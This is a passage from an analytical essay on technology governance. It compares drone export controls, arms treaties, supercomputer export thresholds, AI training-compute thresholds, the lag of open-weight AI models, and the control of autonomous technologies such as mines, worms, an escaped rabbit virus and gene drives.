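China changed this when it began exporting armed drones around 2011. It had applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members had not admitted it. Of the 18 states that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 bought them from China. Some of the buyers, including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, had first asked the United States, which refused.

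However, most of the Chinese models carried less than 500 kilograms, so a member of the regime could have sold similar ones without breaking its strictest rule. Turkey, a member since 1997, has exported its Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, to more than two dozen countries. Chinese and Turkish sales mainly undermined American export policy, which was stricter on such aircraft than the regime required. In July 2020, partly because American companies were losing sales, the United States announced that it would no longer presume refusal for drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour. As with encryption, the government relaxed a control that foreign suppliers had already weakened.

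Whether the regime failed therefore depends on the aim it is judged against. Its purpose is to limit ways of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the spread of the TB2 did little to undermine that. An attempt to restrict armed drones to a few trusted holders did fail. By 2024 even the difference between large and small exporters mattered less, because Ukraine was building more than a million small attack drones a year, largely from commercial parts.

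### Whether the number of holders matters more than speed

Scharre and Lamberth argue that control is easier when fewer states have to agree, and they attribute the Cold War agreements partly to there being only two great powers. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement for a decade, and one defection ends it, the agreement has a 90 percent chance of surviving with two parties, 63 percent with nine, and 34 percent with 21. Real governments do not decide independently, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect, not its size.

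Three agreements between Washington and Moscow provide a rough test, because each began with two powers and ended after others had become important.

| Agreement | In force | Who else came to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting missile defences | 1972–2002 | North Korea and Iran |
| Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles | 1988–2019 | China |
| New START, limiting long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | China |

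The spread of missiles that put pressure on these agreements was slow, so anyone who looked only at speed would have expected the agreements to last. North Korea had worked on missiles for about two decades before the United States announced its withdrawal from the missile defence treaty. China also built up its intermediate-range missiles over decades. By 2017, according to the American commander in the Pacific, about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the 1987 treaty if China had belonged to it.

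New START is a useful case because a warning preceded its expiry. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth wrote that Russia and the United States could still agree to limit their arsenals without other countries because both arsenals were far larger than anyone else's, and that China's build-up could change this. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, so China was at most one cause. Governments that want to leave a treaty may also use a third country as an excuse.

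The number that matters is how many states could break an agreement in a way that would make the others reconsider, not how many have joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties and has outlasted all three of these agreements, but most of its members had no prospect of building a bomb and so gave up little by joining. Even the number of states that could break an agreement is not decisive. The naval treaty of 1922 had the same five powers throughout and ended because one of them, Japan, no longer accepted its share.

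The number of countries that hold a technology also matters less when a state benefits from restraint whatever others do. Dozens of countries could make land mines, but the 1997 ban still changed a great deal, because a country that clears its own minefields is safer even if Russia keeps its mines. Intermediate-range missiles are different, because a country that gives them up gains no safety if a neighbour is building them.

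Export controls depend on how many capable suppliers are outside the agreement, and even one can be enough to undermine them. North Korea supplied missiles to several countries that members of the regime had refused, and after China entered the market, the number of states with armed drones rose sevenfold. In the three treaties and two export markets considered here, the number of independent suppliers or rivals is a better predictor of governance difficulty than speed of spread, but these are too few cases to be conclusive.

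### How many developers are near the frontier

For about a year after its release in March 2023, no other model matched GPT-4. By late May 2026, at least four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) were within five points of the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were within ten. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about eight points.

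A different index also showed several developers close behind the leaders on 1 September. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and its ranking lists models rather than companies.

All seven companies in the May count are American or Chinese, so an agreement to limit the training of frontier models would need the consent of very few governments, perhaps only two at first. The missile treaties also began with two governments. Falling training costs may let developers in other countries reach a given capability later, and an agreement that left those countries out could come under the same pressure as the missile treaties.

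The number of users is far larger and has grown much faster. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI can close their accounts or change the model, so they do not hold the technology as a state holds a missile. But they still make restrictions harder to impose, as banks and online shops did with encryption.

### How far behind open-weight models are

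Anyone can hold an open-weight model, so the gap between the best open and closed models shows roughly how long a new capability stays with a few companies. To measure this gap, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January to late May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The closed model counted as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark data, which is a lenient standard. A stricter version required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

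The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on science, mathematics, programming, abstract reasoning and hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give more recent estimates of how far open models lag. Raschka counted the days open models took to match earlier scores by frontier models.

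| Source and date | Open model | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on networks |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
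| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI, which included tests that are not public, estimated a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the public tests. If so, the longer estimates are more accurate for new kinds of work.

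It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months for 2023 to 2025 and four for early 2026, but AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from its range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. All these figures leave out finished but unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

The largest models need expensive servers, so some people who can download one can't run it. This delays the spread of capabilities only modestly. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

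### What a lag of months is worth

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, their developers can watch for abuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options once somebody releases comparable weights, and that users can then remove the safeguards. In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would bring similar abilities to open models between August and November, although AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

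Whether the lag between closed and open models is long enough depends on the defence. A software company can fix a known flaw in weeks, but hospitals and factories may run old systems for years. Even a fix within weeks can come too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. New laws usually take longer than any of the measured lags, so a government that starts drafting one when a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably finish after an open model has it.

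A lag gives much less protection against accidents, because the first developer to build a dangerous system can cause one before anybody copies it. The lead matters mainly because it affects how much competitive pressure that developer faces. A company four months ahead can spend about four months on extra testing before a competitor catches up, while a company with no lead falls behind if it stops to test at all. More developers also means more chances for one of them to make a serious mistake. If each of seven had an independent 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 13 percent. A longer lag would at least give followers time to learn from the leader's mistakes, if the leader disclosed them.

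The military advantage from a lead in AI depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long an armed force takes to use it. CAISI estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Armed forces commonly take years to buy equipment, retrain people and change their plans, so a rival may have an equally good model before the leader has fielded its own. By Horowitz's argument, the side that reorganises faster could gain more than the side that invented the technology. Hacking is probably an exception, because an intelligence agency can use a better model almost at once, and eight months of access to a rival's networks could be valuable long after the rival's models have caught up.

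## Rules that go out of date as the technology changes

If a government takes two years to write a rule about AI, several generations of models will appear in the meantime. Tucker and Suleyman both treat rapid advance as an obstacle to control. Regulators may learn what to forbid only when the technology is already widespread, or a sensible rule may become useless because its wording no longer fits the technology it was meant to control. The first problem calls for earlier study of the risks, and the second for rules that officials can revise.

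### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980 how a government can still change the course of a young technology but does not know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is plain, firms and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz, 2025, *A theory of international technology regulation*).

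Governments have regulated some technologies well, which would be impossible if the dilemma were taken literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and gives off pollutants that chemists understand. Governments did catch up with car pollution, though they let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they required cleaner ones. The article also counts civilian nuclear power as a success, because competent organisations run a small number of plants and build in several layers of protection.

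Rabitz extends Collingridge's argument to agreements between states. When a technology is new, nobody is sure of its risks, and the few countries that have it want different rules from everyone else, so states settle for declarations and voluntary guidelines. As the uncertainty shrinks and more countries acquire the technology, a binding treaty becomes easier to negotiate. By then, however, industries and official routines have grown up around the voluntary guidelines, and the treaty mostly turns those guidelines into law. Rabitz's example is the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, which closely mirrored less binding arrangements from the 1960s and 1970s.

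Rabitz offers nuclear power and synthetic biology as illustrations, which are weaker evidence than a test. The nuclear case can also be explained differently, since a treaty may copy old guidelines because they worked, and the safety record described in the law review article suggests that many of them did. The theory is also more about a technology's age than its speed. Cars advanced slowly and still became entrenched. To see how speed affects a rule, we need a case where officials knew early what they wanted to control and kept trying to describe it.

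### Export limits on fast computers

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they help to design weapons, break codes and manage battles. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any machine above a set level. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the successive levels. From 1996, the levels below apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. Military buyers faced lower limits until August 2000.

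| Change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, but ordinary products kept overtaking it. By 2002 a single Intel Itanium chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, 33 times the 1992 limit, and in 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

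Each new limit soon went out of date because officials asked manufacturers what they would be selling within about six months and set the limit just above that. In August 2000 the industry expected servers rated at 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so officials set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 Itanium chips.

Congress slowed revision with a 1997 law that required the president to justify each increase in the limit, then wait six months before the new limit applied to advance notice of exports. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. The law also required officials to visit exported machines, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence. President Clinton wanted to end the controls in January 2001 but kept them because the law required it. One procedural rule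 still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS in 2006 because officials had overlooked it during several increases.

Buyers could also get around the limit without faster chips, by linking many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective for this reason. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. One was in a research centre in India, a country on the restricted list. Experts at the Los Alamos laboratory cautioned that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so a cluster was not a perfect substitute for a supercomputer.

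MTOPS was also a poor measure of performance. It depended mainly on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how fast the machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. Machines with the same rating could differ twofold in real performance. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments had already described MTOPS as a poor basis for export controls. In 2000 and 2001, the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies all recommended dropping it. Officials kept it for five more years, partly because there was no agreed replacement.

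The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, took effect in April 2006:

APP = sum over processors of (weight × speed)

Speed here means trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were common in specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for ordinary chips. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, while a cluster of ordinary chips needed one only above 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that this would concentrate controls on specialised machines and release those that Chinese buyers could already assemble themselves. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that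 officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75. Of 29 computers they had licensed with strict conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed to raise this limit too in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

The new formula deliberately ignored calculations on short numbers because cheap consumer chips did so many of them. Developers now train AI models mostly with such calculations, so the United States needed another measure when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its rules included a test of how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip with connections slowed just enough to pass. Officials dropped the test a year later.

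By 2000, the control had failed in its aim of keeping militarily useful computing from countries of concern. This was partly because of how fast computers improved, a problem that no better unit of measurement could have fixed. The computing power needed for a given military task stays roughly the same while machines improve. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, so once the limit passed 958, the control no longer covered machines of that kind. Each increase in the limit kept the rule workable but gave up part of its purpose. That left the more modest aim of staying ahead by withholding only the fastest machines.

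### Gas cylinders and balloons

The 1899 Hague declarations are a second test of fixed wording. One banned projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 the German army fired shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant, so spreading the irritant was not their sole object. At Ypres in April 1915 German troops released chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry it, so they used no projectiles.

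The wording gave Germany a legal excuse for using gas, but it probably did not determine whether gas was used. Both sides were soon firing shells filled with little except gas, which the declaration plainly banned. A better definition would have removed the excuse, but the reasons for using gas would have remained.

The declaration on balloons was better drafted than its reputation suggests. It covered explosives dropped from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes. The delegates limited it to five years because nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to hit a target, and an American delegate, William Crozier, argued that a more accurate weapon might one day shorten wars. The Wright brothers flew before the five years were up. In 1907 states also banned bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", partly with aircraft in mind.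 But "undefended" came from siege warfare, where it described a town that troops could enter unopposed. Bomber crews wanted to destroy factories and railways far behind the front, and the old term gave them little guidance. So a rule can be general enough to cover a new machine and still not fit the way armies use it.

Later treaties defined what they banned by its effect or purpose. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered poisonous gases and all similar liquids, materials or devices, however an army delivered them. The Biological Weapons Convention covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies to a virus that somebody builds from purchased DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for a hostile purpose, and separately lists chemicals for inspectors to track. The ban therefore covered the Soviet nerve agents known as Novichok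 from the start, although members added them to the lists only in 2019, after an attack with one in England.

These definitions have aged well, but someone has to judge what a thing is for. Scharre and Lamberth argue that agreements work best with a simple, clear line, such as "no gas", that both sides can recognise during a war. Broad wording can also cover too much. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of an export control group to restrict "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. Security companies use similar tools to find and repair flaws. Industry opposition forced the United States to withdraw its version of the rule and negotiate a narrower one in 2017 (Jones 2021, *Trading Emerging Technologies*).

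### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

The rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference lasted, even though they were early and technical and the field was moving fast. The scientists there expected to be wrong, so they recommended strict precautions at first and looser ones as the risks became clearer. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines. The guidelines ranked experiments by suspected danger and set a level of laboratory containment for each rank. For riskier work, they also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and they banned a few kinds of experiment.

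NIH scientists then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Specialists who met in 1977 also concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically become an epidemic germ. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1978 and again over the next few years, and by the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments.

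Several conditions made this possible. An advisory committee could recommend changes to the guidelines without a new law, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. The NIH could punish offenders by withholding money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval. There was little commercial pressure at first, since the first drug made with the method, human insulin, reached patients only in 1982. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists risks from research, as opposed to products already in use, among those that societies have generally managed well.

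The most important condition was probably that a safe experiment could settle much of the argument within a few years. In *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation*, Rabitz (2019) finds that international bodies largely failed to adapt their rules to genome editing and synthetic biology, and that knowledge explains this failure better than institutional design does. Rapid advances in biology therefore made one set of rules out of date but not the other.

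But Asilomar only shows that rules can be loosened in time. Nearly every researcher wanted fewer restrictions, so it was easy to act on good news about safety. If the mice had fallen ill, the NIH would have had to tighten rules on laboratories already at work, and we don't know whether the laboratories would have complied. The guidelines may also look successful partly because the danger was small.

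Across these cases, rapid technical advances reliably made fixed technical definitions out of date. They made control itself fail only where the aim was to deny others a fixed capability that ordinary products would soon provide. A rule meant to manage the newest and riskiest work can keep up, as long as somebody has the authority and the evidence to revise it.

### Thresholds for training compute

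Laws on frontier AI rely on a number much like MTOPS. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked, also used it.

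European negotiators settled on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023, when only a few models exceeded it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the compute used for the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, it grew about seventyfold in those 32 months.

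By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might have been. When developers disclosed too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI estimated it for some models from their test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was probably the first model above 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

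If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² in late 2026. If it falls only threefold a year, the model would still take about 4 × 10²³, far below every threshold.

Users can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the European, American federal and British thresholds all ignore this computing at the time of use. In Ansari's illustration, a system trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ by working harder on each answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that counts both:

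capability ≈ *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(compute at the time of use)

If *a* and *b* were equal, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute could catch up by using a hundred times as much compute on each answer. The real weights vary with the task, and a regulator cannot know how much computing a future user will buy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6 times.

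A rule could instead apply to the companies that run models. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict the use of models and finds that big providers already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and many lose their effect once people can download a model's weights.

AI is improving faster than most legislatures can act. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a regulatory threshold that takes two years to revise would fall about 28 points behind, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is an imperfect guide to usefulness, since neither model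 met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Epoch AI tried them on its own work.

The thresholds are easier to revise in Europe than in the American states. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act sets no formula or timetable for such changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its abilities or its number of users. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and may argue that their model is not risky, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

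Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. Some experts have proposed raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, because so many models now exceed 10²⁵. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, and the Act does define the relevant capabilities by comparison with those models. But a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking stays dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall, bringing in more and smaller developers each time. The computer export limits and the NIH guidelines only ever moved in the direction that industry wanted.

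## Machines and organisms that act without an operator

Rules on training compute apply to a developer while it builds a model. Once the model is running, it can take hundreds of steps that nobody chose individually. Suleyman lists this autonomy as one of the reasons AI is hard to contain. Land mines and viruses also act without anyone directing them.

Autonomy could weaken control in three ways. It can separate a harmful act from any responsible person, since the soldier who buried a mine may be far away or dead when somebody steps on it. It can spread effects beyond the place the user intended. It can also make a technology hard to recall once it is released. None of this makes a technology easier to acquire, because a mine set off by its victim needs as much explosive as one that a soldier sets off by wire. If autonomy defeats control, it should do so mainly where the aim is to limit use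 rather than acquisition.

AI has few close historical precedents. A mine reacts to touch, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) repeats fixed instructions, and a virus makes no plans. These cases show what can happen when nobody directs each step, but not what can happen when a machine works out its own steps towards a goal.

### Naval mines

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted along the Chinese coast long after the fighting. China told the 1907 Hague peace conference that they had killed five or six hundred of its civilians. The conference adopted a convention on contact mines whose preamble, in the text published by the US State Department, describes a complete ban as impossible. Instead, the delegates tried to limit how long a mine could act alone. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after its user lost control of it, and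 an anchored one as soon as it broke loose. After a war, each country was to remove its own mines.

The rules had large gaps. They banned laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming that it was also targeting warships. Countries without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applied only if every country in the war was a party to it. Russia never signed it, and the Dutch government's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* lists Bulgaria as signing without ratifying. The convention therefore did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law.

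On 5 August 1914, the German minelayer *Königin Luise* laid mines off the English coast before British ships sank it. The next day HMS *Amphion* struck one of the mines and sank, and some of the German sailors it had rescued were among the dead. Mines went on to sink more than 250 British merchant ships, and thousands drifted ashore in the neutral Netherlands. In 1918, Britain and the United States laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway, which took much of 1919 to clear.

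The convention failed to limit how navies used mines, but autonomy was probably not the main reason. Navies also broke the rule on submarines, which had a captain aboard who could see the target. Autonomy more clearly affected the damage, because mines struck neutral ships and even the side that laid them, and stayed dangerous after the war.

### Land mines

Autonomy was a bigger problem for the 1980 rules on land mines. An army could obey them by marking a minefield, but the mines would remain after the signs had rotted and the people who knew about them had left. In 1996 states used the same idea as the one-hour limit of 1907 and tried to shorten the life of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten of the anti-personnel type must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

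The 1997 ban applied earlier, while mines were still in a warehouse and somebody was in charge of them. Members had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although many have needed extensions for clearance. The ban did much better than the 1980 rules, probably in part because a government that has destroyed its mines no longer has to rely on every soldier to lay them correctly or on anyone to look after them for decades.

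The ban suffered its largest setback in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members.

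All five countries cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a reason for leaving. They had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, while Russia stayed outside, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the plans also followed American suggestions that the United States might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, argues that leaving signals resolve more than it improves defence. It warns mainly of the danger to the countries' own citizens, since civilians made up 85 percent of recorded mine casualties in 2023.

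Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country cannot withdraw from the treaty during an armed conflict. Ukraine instead claims that it can "suspend" some of its obligations. According to the United Nations, the Landmine Monitor, a research project that tracks the treaty, disputes this and reports signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024–25.

Autonomy alone cannot explain the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. Mines appeal to a country with a long border and a small army partly because they guard ground without soldiers, but they were just as autonomous when Latvia joined the treaty in 2005. What has changed since then is the threat from Russia. About 160 countries remain in the treaty.

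Some researchers want to control autonomous weapons through a similar coalition of willing states. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend copying the talks that led to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. Those talks had an agreed goal and a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote, and included campaign groups. This approach would prevent the major military powers from vetoing a treaty, but it would not bind them. Lithuania left the cluster bomb treaty in March 2025, which suggests that such a coalition can lose members when a state outside it becomes more threatening.

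### Computer worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many became too slow to use. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. After Morris saw what was happening, a friend of his sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the congestion it had caused delayed the message.

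A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under a 1986 computer crime statute, even though his worm spread without an operator. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. On appeal, Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but the court held that prosecutors only had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation. The government also paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to later attacks.

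NotPetya did far more damage than the Morris worm. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers with this and other attacks, but none has stood trial. Investigators identified suspects in both cases, but only Morris lived where American police could arrest him.

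The speed of a worm leaves little time to correct a mistake. If the number of infected machines doubles every *d* seconds and people need *T* seconds to respond, one copy becomes

2^(*T*/*d*)

copies before they act. The Slammer worm of 2003 initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become about 130 in a minute and 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Growth slowed as networks filled up, but Slammer still reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. No official could have intervened in time. The best protection was to fix the flaw beforehand, and Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

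### An escaped virus and gene drives

In March 1995, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, set up a quarantine station on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to test a virus that kills rabbits. Australia had about 300 million rabbits, and scientists planned to release the virus in 1998 if it proved suitable. Staff checked the fences every day, tested wild rabbits outside the pens, and used traps and sprays against insects that might carry the virus.

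The rabbit calicivirus being tested on Wardang Island escaped after six months. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Warm weather a few days later brought out more insects, which probably helped the virus spread between sites within the quarantine area. The virus reached the mainland and was in Queensland by December. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) reports that it then spread through Queensland at 91 kilometres a month or more. Rabbit numbers across Australia fell by about 60 percent.

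The scientists had identified the virus's likely escape route and taken precautions, but it escaped anyway. The result was close to what the government had wanted, partly by luck. If the virus had attacked native animals, nobody could have withdrawn it.

The escape also made the virus easier to acquire. Once it was spreading on its own in the wild, a farmer could get it from a dead rabbit instead of a laboratory. In August 1997, New Zealand farmers tired of waiting for official approval smuggled in organs from infected Australian rabbits. They introduced the disease in at least six districts, according to Animal People's *Germ war on rabbits* (1997).

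A gene drive could spread through a wild population in a similar way. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If the drive works perfectly and does not harm its carriers, and the animals mate at random, the share of gene copies that carry it after *n* generations is

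1 − (1 − *p*)^(2ⁿ)

where *p* is the starting share. A drive that starts at 1 percent reaches 47 percent after six generations and over 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1 percent. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations with a drive that makes females sterile.

There is no publicly known release of a gene drive into the wild. Genetically modified organisms generally need a national permit before release. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which do not include the United States, called for a risk assessment of each proposed release and, where appropriate, consent from the communities affected. The World Health Organization recommends testing modified mosquitoes in stages, starting in the laboratory. The hardest stage is the first field trial, because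 a self-sustaining drive may spread even from a small release. Some researchers are therefore designing drives that die out after a limited number of generations.

These rules have not been tested much. Few laboratories can build a useful gene drive, most of them want public approval, and releasing one early would make little money. Still, laboratories have held back so far partly because a release would be so hard to undo.

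### What autonomy predicted

| Case | Aim of control | Did it hold? | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mines, 1907–18 | Limit use | No | Harm to neutral ships, and after the war |
| Land mines, 1980 rules | Limit use | No | Mines outlasted the precautions around them |
| Land mines, 1997 ban | End possession and use | Mostly, among members | Little effect on the destruction of stocks |
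| Worms, 1988 and 2017 | Deter release through criminal law | No | Damage beyond the target, faster than people could respond |
| Rabbit virus, 1995 | Contain a trial | No | Spread over a continent, and easy smuggling |
| Gene drives, since 2018 | Prevent unapproved release | So far | More caution before release |

Autonomy did not predict whether rules would fail to stop people from acquiring a technology. The mine ban led most countries to give up an autonomous weapon, and autonomy clearly made acquisition easier only for the rabbit virus, after it had already escaped. Autonomy better predicts whether rules will fail to limit a technology's use, especially rules that depend on someone looking after it once it is in place. But the naval mine rule would probably have failed anyway, and criminal law often fails to deter attacks that people carry out by hand.

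The lack of an operator had its clearest effect on the damage done after control had failed. In every case with a release, harm or spread went beyond what the user intended or could stop. The more successful controls applied before release, while the mines were still in a warehouse or the modified mosquitoes in a cage. With so few cases, this is only a tendency, but the mechanism is visible in each.

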